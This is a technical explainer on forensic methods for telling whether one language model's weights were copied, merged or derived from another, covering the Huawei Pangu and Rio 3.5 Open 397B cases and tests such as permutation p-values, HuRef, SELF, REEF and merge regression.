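Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had upcycled Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

Their main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves, based on correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers also looked at known derivatives. The most relevant to Pangu was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model. The researchers reported that its curves remained strongly similar to its parent's.

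The group also pointed to a copyright notice in Pangu's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, according to Zhang (2025). The notice was good evidence that Huawei had reused code, but not that it had reused weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. The lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had its own architectural innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained available, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The dispute drew international coverage, but Bin Adil and Aamir complain that nobody independent could repeat the analysis.

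How unusual 0.927 is depends on the values for other pairs of models. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for the standard-deviation method on many such pairs, though not on Pangu. They also tested their own measure, Trace.

| Pairs | Standard-deviation curves | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 27 independent pairs | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| 10 pairs from the same series but of different sizes | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
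| 20 pairs of base model and derivative | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

On these figures, the original background of 0.3 to 0.7 is much too low. Fifteen of the 27 independent pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. Treating the Pangu pair as independent too gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(27 + 1), or 21%, which is too high to justify an accusation.

However, the re-test calls for caution. Trace also correlates curves over the layers, but it uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights instead of the standard deviation. When the weights average about 0 and every layer has the same shape, these two quantities differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect a correlation. The two measures should therefore nearly agree on attention matrices, but Mistral 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B scored 0.928 on one and 0.170 on the other.

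Trace also covers the three kinds of MLP matrix, but their correlations would have to average about −0.84 to explain the gap, which seems implausible. The re-test may have calculated the standard-deviation score differently from the original paper. For example, joining the four attention curves into one list would raise the correlation between unrelated models, because many models tend to have larger weights in the same kinds of matrix.

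If that is what happened, Trace may be a better guide to the original background. No independent pair scored above 0.622 on it, which is close to what Yoon and colleagues reported. But that would not settle the case against Huawei either, because Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, which share a training recipe but no weights, scored 0.930. A value like Pangu's can therefore arise without copying if two developers train in similar enough ways, and the curves alone cannot show whether Huawei and Alibaba trained that similarly.

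The method's good benchmark results are of little help in judging Pangu. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* reports that the method detected 99.2% of related pairs on the LeaFBench benchmark, at a 1% false positive rate. But in the data from Chen and colleagues, all the derivatives scored at least 0.997 and all the other pairs at most 0.986. A threshold between those values would separate the two groups perfectly, and would put Pangu, at 0.927, with the models that are not derivatives. Those derivatives had only gone through fine-tuning or similar post-training, whereas Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. A heavily retrained copy may score as low as Pangu did, but testing this would take several known copies with comparable amounts of further training.

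The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. The February 2026 version of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* still lists Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

### Choosing relatives and strangers for comparison

An auditor should always report a similarity score alongside scores for pairs of models known to be related and pairs known to be unrelated, all computed with the same code. Baseline scores from another paper are a poor substitute, even if the measure has the same name. For example, *FNF* reports consistently high scores for clearly unrelated models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between two sets of vectors. But Chen and colleagues tested a method that applies CKA to attention weights after matching up the layers, and none of their 27 independent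 pairs scored above 0.01.

The unrelated models used for comparison should resemble the suspected model in everything except descent. Phi was a good choice in the Solar case because it was also a mixture-of-experts model and its normalisation vectors had the same length. If the suspicion rests on one kind of tensor, the auditor needs scores for that kind of tensor in the unrelated models. A baseline from ordinary weight matrices would have made Solar's 0.99 look like strong evidence of shared descent.

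The models used as an unrelated baseline must also actually be unrelated. Chen and colleagues classed Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B as models of the same series that differ in size. On the attention-weight version of CKA, this pair scored 0.667, while no other pair in that group scored above 0.09. The most likely explanation is that the two models share weights. An auditor who treated them as unrelated would set the threshold too high and miss real copies. Models from different developers are safer, but including some separately trained models with similar recipes is useful because they show how much of a score the recipe can explain.

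The known relatives should have changed about as much as the suspect model is alleged to have. INTELLECT-3 was a suitable comparison for Solar because Ko had alleged that Solar was copied and fine-tuned. If the allegation is instead that a model was upcycled and then trained on trillions of tokens, the comparison needs upcycled models that also had long further training, and few developers have documented such models.

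The number of independent pairs limits how strong the conclusion can be. Even if a suspect scored higher than all 27, simple counting would give a p-value of 1/28, or about 4%. The pairs also come from just eight models, each of which appears in several pairs, so they provide less information than 27 pairs with no models in common.

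## Testing whether two models share a random start, even after disguise

A similarity score needs a baseline of unrelated models, and suitable ones are scarce. Zhu and colleagues presented a test at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that generates the baseline from one of the two models being compared. Its p-value is exact under two assumptions about how one of the developers trained their model.

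The null hypothesis is again that the two developers drew their starting weights independently. Everything else, including the training data and its order, counts as a fixed part of the procedure that turned those weights into the final ones.

### Reordered copies as a baseline

In Llama-style models, the MLP part of each layer has three matrices, called gate (G), up (U) and down (D). For an input *x* it computes

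f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here σ is a fixed function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of these lists is a hidden unit, with its own row in G, row in U and column in D. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer. If someone swaps two units and moves their rows and columns together, multiplying by D adds up the same terms in a different order, so the output stays the same.

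The order of the units is therefore arbitrary and set by the random start. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, which an independently trained model does not share.

To use this, an auditor first computes a similarity score between models A and B, such as the distance between their weights with a minus sign in front. She then makes T copies of A, shuffles the hidden units of each copy at random, and scores each copy against B. If B descends from A, shuffling destroys the unit-by-unit match, so the original should score higher than the copies. If the models are independent, the original order has no advantage. The p-value is

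p = (1 + number of copies that score higher than the original) / (T + 1)

with any ties broken at random.

The p-value is valid under two assumptions, both about model A:

- **Invariant initialisation:** reordering the units does not change how likely a set of starting weights is. This holds if the developer draws every number in a matrix independently from the same distribution, as the OLMo 2 developers did.
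- **Equivariant training:** if the developer had started from reordered weights, training would have produced the same final model with its units reordered in the same way. The standard training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, satisfy this because they ignore a unit's position. A developer who set a different learning rate for each unit number would violate it.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, violates the strict form of the second assumption. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem that covers dropout.

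Under these assumptions, A's developer was just as likely to have produced any of the shuffled copies as the original. If B is independent of A, the original is therefore equally likely to take any rank when the T + 1 versions are compared with B. The p-value is then equally likely to be 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1) and so on up to 1, so it is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time.

The theorem assumes nothing about how B's developer trained it. A company that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test B without trusting B's developer. If that developer copied the company's model and then shuffled its units, the test will probably miss the copy, but the shuffling will not make false accusations more likely.

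### The 0.01 limit and the matching statistic

Zhu and colleagues ran the distance version with 99 copies. The p-value was 0.26 for Llama 2 7B and the independently trained OpenLLaMA, which corresponds to 25 copies scoring higher than the original. No copy scored higher for Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna 7B v1.5, so the p-value was (0 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.01.

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot be smaller than 0.01, however close the match. That is too weak for a search through many candidates. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 copies, each requiring a new comparison of about seven billion weights.

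The researchers avoid this limit with a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known in advance. They take the up matrix from the same layer of both models and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity. Most rows should pair with the row in the same position if the models are related, whereas every pairing is equally likely if they are independent.

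Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *dᵢ* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units, and the algorithm pairs the first three with their counterparts but swaps the last two. Then Σ dᵢ² = 2 and r = 0.9. Of the 120 possible pairings, five have an r of at least 0.9 (the perfect pairing and the four that swap two neighbours), so the p-value is 5/120, or 4.2%.

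For layers with thousands of units, a standard formula converts *r* into a p-value without any counting, and a close match gives an extremely small p-value. The auditor can also combine the layers' p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Shuffling the units in one layer does not affect the others, so the p-values are independent under the null hypothesis, and for L layers, −2 Σ ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

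A variant pairs units by their activations instead of their weights. Both models process the same token sequences, and the algorithm pairs units that respond similarly.

### Results on models with known ancestry

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. Of these pairs, 69 are related and 141 are independent. Every related pair had a p-value of 0.01 on the distance test and below 10⁻³⁰⁷ on both matching tests. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. These are some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

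| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
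| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The two Vicuna models share a name and a developer but have different base models, and the test separated them correctly. Llemma was the hardest case, because its 750 billion tokens of further training amount to 37.5% of what Llama 2 received. Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Llama 7B's or Amber's did, although CodeLlama is the only one of the three related to Llama 2.

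The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Matching its weights with those of Llama 2 70B gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which confirms shared descent. The same test on Llama 3.1 70B, which comes from the same company as Llama 2, gave a p-value of 0.57.

To check that similar training does not trigger the test, they trained two OLMo 7B models on the same dataset, with different random starts and data orders. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, with no sign that the models were related. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a normal training run. The theorem is a stronger guarantee than the experiment for the exact tests.

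A high p-value does not rule out distillation, since a distilled model with its own random start counts as independent. But a model labeled as distilled may also have inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues' later test gave a value of about 10⁻⁶³ for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, which suggests that DistilGPT2 inherited weights as well.

A tiny p-value does not prove copying, because two developers could have started from the same published random weights or used the same software with the same random seed. The two Pythia runs that Ritch compared would count as related for this reason, although neither is a copy of the other.

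### How someone can disguise a copy

Shuffling the hidden units of a stolen model takes almost no effort and leaves its outputs unchanged. The matching algorithm may still pair the units correctly, but their positions no longer agree, so the first set of tests gives a high p-value, as it would for unrelated models. Networks have several other symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same.

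One is in attention, where the model multiplies a query by a key to get a score. If the query is 3 and the key is 4, the score is 12, and doubling one while halving the other still gives 12. The same works for whole matrices, where the score depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Someone can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C if they make the opposite change to W_K:

(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

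Another symmetry affects the whole model. All layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B. A copier can rotate the coordinate system of this list and adjust every matrix that uses it, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The usual normalisation step does not prevent this, because a rotation preserves the list's overall size and the copier can first move the step's learned factors into the neighbouring matrices. After a random rotation, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is close to 0.

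In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) shuffled these shared coordinates throughout OPT-1.3B. The absolute changes in the query weights added up to 2.7 million, but no output score changed by more than 0.0001.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* explains why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce such a disguise by accident. Rotating all the coordinates together does not change the model's error, so the gradient, which determines the direction of each training step, has no component in the direction of the rotation. Simple training algorithms therefore never rotate the model. The argument holds only approximately for Adam, which treats each coordinate separately, but in practice the coordinates stay aligned even after training on trillions of tokens.

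Deliberate disguises also seem to be uncommon. The same paper calls the attention changes extremely rare and reports none in the LeaFBench benchmark's models. A defendant's weights could still contain such a change, so an auditor who finds no match by direct comparison should also use a method that withstands these changes.

### Aligning hidden units before comparing them

Zhu and colleagues' second test runs the same text through both models. In each layer, it pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, once by the output of the gate matrix and once by that of the up matrix, then measures how well the two pairings agree. Someone who shuffles the units has to move the gate and up rows together, so both pairings change in the same way and still agree. In unrelated models, there is no obvious reason for them to agree.

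The researchers could not prove that the result is an exact p-value, but on the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. All 69 related pairs scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test also works on models of different widths and can locate reused layers.

This test requires running both models and solving a large matching problem for every layer. If each layer has 14,336 units, matching one pair of layers starts with about 205 million similarity scores.

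To simulate someone trying to hide that they had copied a model, the researchers replaced each of the 32 MLP blocks in Vicuna 7B v1.5, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original block, started from random weights and was trained to imitate the original. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2. The largest p-value, about 10⁻²⁶, came from the replacement that imitated its original least accurately, and all the others were 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or smaller.

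Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that a positive result can come from close imitation of individual blocks as well as from inherited weights. The replacement blocks had independent random starts, so by the original definition they were unrelated to Llama 2's blocks. The test flagged them because they had learned the same function. Ordinary distillation from text is less likely to trigger the test because it does not show the student what each block of the teacher computes, but the results from the 141 pairs do not establish this.

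*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* describes another way to align models, which it calls MDIR. It needs only the weights and starts with the embeddings, E and E′, of the tokens that both vocabularies contain. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the rotation Ũ that best turns one set of embeddings into the other.
2. Find the reordering P that is closest to Ũ.
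3. Measure their agreement as t = Tr(PŨᵀ), which equals the number of coordinates *d* if they match perfectly.

For a random rotation and a reordering chosen in advance, *t* behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method searches all *d*! reorderings, so it multiplies the probability by that number:

p = d! · exp(−t²/2)

The factor *d*! is enormous, but the exponential easily outweighs it. With 4,096 coordinates, *t* has to reach only about 245, or 6% of its maximum, to give a p-value of one in a million.

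MDIR compares one pair of matrices at a time, so it can run on modest hardware. Its p-value depends on the assumption that all rotations are equally likely for independent models, which is not exactly true of models trained with Adam. MDIR is also designed to find reorderings. After a general rotation, no reordering would be close to Ũ, so the p-value would not be small. According to the paper, some combinations of transformations might also escape detection.

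SeedPrints, by Tong, Wang and colleagues, tests for a shared random start by comparing the models' behaviour. Even before training, a model tends to score some outputs higher than others, and the random seed determines which ones. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), these biases remain detectable throughout training. The method averages each model's output scores or final internal values over many inputs, picks the positions with the highest averages, and tests whether the two models' biases are related. It gives p-values, but it requires running both models, and *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* lists it as unable to compare models with different tokenizers.

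### HuRef's invariant products

HuRef avoids having to undo a disguise by comparing quantities that the disguise cannot change. For a chosen set of tokens with embeddings X, one of these quantities is

X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

Any invertible change to the queries cancels against the matching change to the keys. Reordering or rotating the shared coordinates changes X and the weights in opposite ways, so those changes cancel too. HuRef builds similar products from the value and output matrices and from the MLP. The auditor needs only the embeddings and some matrix multiplications, and does not have to run the full model.

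*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how HuRef can turn the products into an image, so that people can see the resemblance between related models. It also describes how HuRef can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an owner prove cryptographically that they computed the fingerprint correctly without revealing the weights.

The products withstand these disguises better than they withstand long further training. Zhang and colleagues list HuRef and REEF scores from an earlier paper for Llama 2 7B and its derivatives, alongside distances from their own method, SELF. A HuRef or REEF score of 1 means identical, while a lower SELF distance means closer, with a threshold of 24.

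| Derivative | Further training tokens | HuRef | REEF | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 7B | 13 billion | 0.500 | 0.997 | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.995 | 12.66 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.996 | 12.71 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B (pruned) | not listed | 0.351 | 0.968 | 16.81 |

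HuRef's score for Llemma is lower than the 0.385 that Chen and colleagues measured between Llama 2 7B and the unrelated DeepSeek LLM 7B. If the two implementations are comparable, no single threshold can classify both pairs correctly. HuRef's high scores in Chen and colleagues' test came from derivatives with much less further training. Zhu and colleagues also describe weight changes that evade HuRef without changing a model's outputs.

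The dependence on chosen tokens creates a risk of false accusations. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B and raised the similarity of their HuRef fingerprints from 28% to 95% by manipulating only the input. The images HuRef produced also changed from clearly different to similar.

An accuser who chooses the input tokens can therefore manufacture a match. A high HuRef score is weak evidence unless the auditor chose the tokens, or both sides agreed on them, before anyone computed a score. The auditor should also repeat the comparison with fresh tokens.

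### Singular-value spectra

A method that uses only the weights needs no inputs, so an accuser has none to choose. Spectral methods describe a matrix by its singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along its main directions. Reordering or rotating the rows and columns changes those directions but not the singular values.

SELF, a method by Zhang and colleagues, compares two models using products of their query and key matrices. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues (a related measure for square matrices) of W_QᵀW_K, which gives 4,096 numbers per model. These numbers don't change when someone shuffles the shared coordinates or makes opposite changes to queries and keys. SELF rescales them and adds up the absolute differences between the two models.

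In the main test, fine-tuned, pruned and quantised derivatives of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B were at distances below 21 from their base models, and unrelated models were at distances above 34. One Llama 2 model that was pruned but not retrained came closer to the threshold, at 23.3. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B to move it away from its original fingerprint, but its performance deteriorated badly before the distance reached 17.

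They also report distances below 5 for DeepSeek's distilled models and count this as success at detecting distillation. But they compared each one with the Qwen or Llama model that supplied its weights, so the result shows inherited weights and does not identify the teacher model.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer spectral method that reduces the evidence to far fewer numbers. For each layer, the method estimates how many directions the gate matrix uses strongly. It then averages these estimates within eight groups of layers and computes the squared correlation between the two models' eight averages.

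In a test on 29 pairs, related models scored at least 0.97, modified copies at least 0.91 and unrelated models at most 0.23. One of the modified copies had only 26 of its original 32 layers. However, only 14 of the pairs were unrelated. Even two lists of eight independent random numbers would exceed 0.23 in nearly a quarter of cases, so a larger test would probably find higher scores among unrelated models.

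Spectral evidence also differs from the permutation test in that it depends little on the random start. Large random matrices of the same size and scale have almost the same singular values, so differences between two models' spectra come mostly from training. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore produce models with similar spectra from independent starts, as can happen with standard-deviation curves. SELF's main test did not check for this, because none of its unrelated models was a second run of the same recipe.

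### REEF and the similarity of internal representations

REEF, which *REEF* (2024) introduced, compares what the models compute instead of their weights. In the standard setup, the auditor feeds 200 statements to both models and records the internal values at the last token in layer 18. Each model gives a table with one row per statement and one column per coordinate. After subtracting each column's mean, she computes the CKA score, here in its linear form:

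CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two tables, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score measures whether statements that resemble each other in one model also do so in the other. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the coordinates does not change the score. The models can also have different widths. She has to run each model 200 times, but she can store the results and reuse them in later comparisons.

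REEF recognises heavily retrained derivatives well, with a score of 0.996 for Llemma. Its weakness is that unrelated models can also score high. Two papers tested it on LeaFBench, which contains 65 models descended from seven base models. They report these shares of related pairs detected at a 1% false positive rate:

| Method | *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* | Zhang and colleagues |
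|---|---|---|
| REEF | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| HuRef | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| SELF | not tested | 97.9% |
| MDIR | 100% | not tested |

The figures for SELF and MDIR come from their own developers. Zhang and colleagues chose SELF's threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on LeaFBench, which makes their reported accuracy of 99.6% somewhat optimistic. Accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26, so the effect is probably small.

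Part of REEF's problem is that CKA can give unrelated data a high score when the data has many more columns than rows. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.976 for two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. With so many columns, each row in either table resembles itself far more than any other row, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity. For random data with *n* rows and *d* columns, the score is about d/(d + n). A corrected formula that ignores self-resemblance lowered the score for the two tables to 0.001. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) found the same problem in real networks, with a score of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 model and an untrained one.

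The correction only partly solves the problem. When Tang and colleagues applied it to seven models with no common ancestry, every pair still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, so training on similar text apparently leads models to organise statements in similar ways. With the corrected formula at layer 18, Qwen3-1.7B-Base resembled the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) more than its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

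The scores also depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The same pairs scored 0.59 to 0.68 on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. An accuser could pick the dataset that makes two models look most alike. Tang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA but found an average of 0.72 for unrelated pairs with the uncorrected formula. They tested other models and may have prepared the data differently. REEF's suggested cutoff of 0.5 is therefore not safe to use without a new baseline.

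REEF is more useful for ranking possible parents. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 suspect models, with candidates from a pool of 34 models. The correct parent came first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used an easier test, with only six families to choose from and the right one always among them. Both REEF and HuRef identified the right family for all 48 derivatives. An auditor can use REEF to shorten a list of candidates, then test the remaining ones with a method that gives a p-value.

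## Identifying merges, pruned copies and transplanted layers

The tests by Zhu and colleagues can show that two models are related, but not how. To work out how a developer made a model, the auditor has to examine how the two models' weights differ and check which layers of one match which layers of the other.

### Recovering the proportions of a merge

In the simplest merge, a developer mixes a fine-tune A with its base B, using a proportion *a* of the first:

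M = aA + (1 − a)B

Subtracting B from both sides gives

M − B = a(A − B)

The task vector of fine-tune A is A − B, where B is the base model. A merge of A and B therefore differs from B by a scaled-down copy of that vector. Suppose three weights are (2.00, −1.00, 3.00) in the base and (2.10, −1.05, 2.95) in the fine-tune. A merge of 60% fine-tune and 40% base has weights (2.06, −1.03, 2.97). These differ from the base by (0.06, −0.03, −0.03), which is 0.6 times the fine-tune's difference of (0.10, −0.05, −0.05).

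On real weights, the auditor estimates *a* for each tensor by least squares:

a = Σ(M − B)(A − B) / Σ(A − B)²

She also computes the fit cosine, the cosine similarity between M − B and A − B, which is 1 for an exact merge. If M is a separate fine-tune of B, the fit cosine should be close to 0, because different training runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. If M is a light fine-tune of A, the fit cosine is high but *a* is close to 1. A fit cosine near 1 with *a* clearly between 0 and 1 points to a merge.

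Bin Adil and Aamir report that regressing M's weights directly on the parents' weights returns noise, because fine-tunes of the same base typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more with each other. In the example, every weight in a half-and-half mix would be within 0.01 of its value in the true merge, so small errors can greatly change the estimated proportions.

Their solution is to make the proportions sum to one, as they do in an ordinary merge. The base's proportion is then 1 minus all the others, and the equation for several parents becomes

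M − B = Σ λᵢ(Aᵢ − B)

The regression now compares task vectors, which are easy to tell apart, instead of nearly identical lists of weights. The benefit is mainly numerical, since the computer no longer has to recover small differences between large numbers. The constraint adds little information about how to divide the total between the parents. If two parents have almost the same task vector, their shares remain uncertain. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, warns users when the correlation between two task vectors is above 0.95.

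The regression also works for other common merging methods because they are close enough to this arithmetic. Slerp follows an arc from one model to the other instead of a straight line, but the two paths almost coincide for models this similar. TIES drops changes whose signs conflict between parents, and DARE drops changes at random. This mostly adds noise to the fit and barely changes the estimated proportions.

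### Rio 3.5 Open 397B

In June 2026, IplanRIO, the IT company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, released Rio 3.5 Open 397B. In the original model card, IplanRIO said it had developed the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026). On June 14, a user named 00INDEX wrote in the code repository of the Chinese lab Nex-AGI that Rio was a direct merge of Qwen with the lab's own model.

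That model, Nex-N2-Pro, is a further-trained version of the same Qwen model, according to Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro*. The simple equation therefore applies, with Rio as M, Nex as A and Qwen as B. AkitaOnRails lists Nex-AGI's published results. The last column, calculated from the fit cosine, is the length of the part of Rio − Qwen that the merge does not explain, relative to the full length of Rio − Qwen.

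| Part of the model | *a* | Fit cosine | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% |
| Output matrix | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% |

The accusation's headline rounded these proportions to 0.6 and 0.4. Nex-AGI said the pattern held in all 60 layers and that other fine-tunes did not fit it, according to a copy of the post in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026). Two teams fine-tuning Qwen separately would be extremely unlikely to produce fit cosines like these.

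The small differences in *a* are harder to interpret. For the routed experts, Nex-AGI gave a spread of ±0.0016, so the gap between 0.571 and 0.585 is probably not random variation. IplanRIO may have used slightly different proportions for different parts of the model, or rounding may have shifted the estimates. Rounding could also account for the unexplained part. If Nex's training changed the weights by about 2%, storing the merged weights in bfloat16 would leave a remainder of roughly this size. A little further training would also leave a remainder. Nex-AGI said it had found no evidence that IplanRIO had done any training, but the fit cannot rule out a small amount.

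The regression also doesn't show which model came first. The same numbers also fit Nex = Qwen + 1.75(Rio − Qwen), which would make Nex an exaggerated version of Rio. Rio's answers about its identity helped to settle the order. Nex-AGI removed the system prompt that told the model it was Rio, then asked it 120 questions about its identity. It called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, but Nex is a little-known name, and training on Nex's outputs would not explain the match between the weights.

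Nex-AGI was an interested party, and AkitaOnRails did not repeat its weight analysis. However, IplanRIO soon confirmed to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that it had merged the two models, and blamed human error for the missing credit (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). It said it had chosen merging because the method gives good results with little compute. The admission establishes the two parents, but the evidence for the exact proportions still comes only from Nex-AGI's analysis.

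IplanRIO said that it had also trained the model but had uploaded the plain merge by mistake. In the corrected model card, prefeitura-rio called the further training on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own outputs with guidance from a stronger model. Nex-AGI had analysed only the first upload, so its results neither support nor refute the claim of further training.

On June 20 the card still included a promise to provide the correct model "as soon as possible". In July, tarruda still described Rio as a merge of Nex and Qwen in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a quantised copy. It is unclear whether IplanRIO ever released the distilled version. If it did, an auditor could repeat the regression on that version. Substantial further training should add changes that do not lie along Nex's task vector, so the fit cosine should be lower than for the first upload.

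AkitaOnRails reports that IplanRIO removed many of the original weight files from its repository after the accusation, so anyone checking the analysis needs an earlier copy. Such copies can also preserve the original error. In late June, a repository belonging to another account, Manusagents, still carried prefeitura-rio's original description, which presented the model as IplanRIO's own work.

### Checking the method against published recipes

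Some developers publish the exact settings of their merges, so researchers can check whether a regression recovers them. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for two merges of models with seven billion weights, and also tested a fine-tune of one of them. They sampled about 500,000 weights for each kind of matrix, using the same positions in every model. This works because a merge mixes each position separately.

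The first merge, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary with depth. In the attention matrices, one parent's share goes from 0 in the first layer through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 in the last. In the MLP matrices, the other parent's share follows this pattern. A single fit over the whole model gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356, which miss this variation. Fitting each layer separately recovered the curves, with a correlation of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLP. The main error in the MLP curve was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical, so the data cannot determine their shares.

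Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes with DARE and TIES. The regression came close to the published proportions, although two of the parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987:

| Model | Published | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Base | 0 | −0.01 |

Even so, modelDNA labelled the result "ambiguous" rather than a merge. The label depends on the fraction of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. Bin Adil and Aamir expect a value near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge with further fine-tuning, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune. They set the threshold at 0.30, and Monarch scored 0.219.

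DARE explains much of the low score. The recipe kept a random 60% of the changes, and DARE scales up the changes it keeps to compensate. This adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of 82% of the original change (√(1/0.6 − 1)). The noise averages out when the regression estimates three proportions from 500,000 weights, but no mixture of the parents can remove the error it leaves in individual weights.

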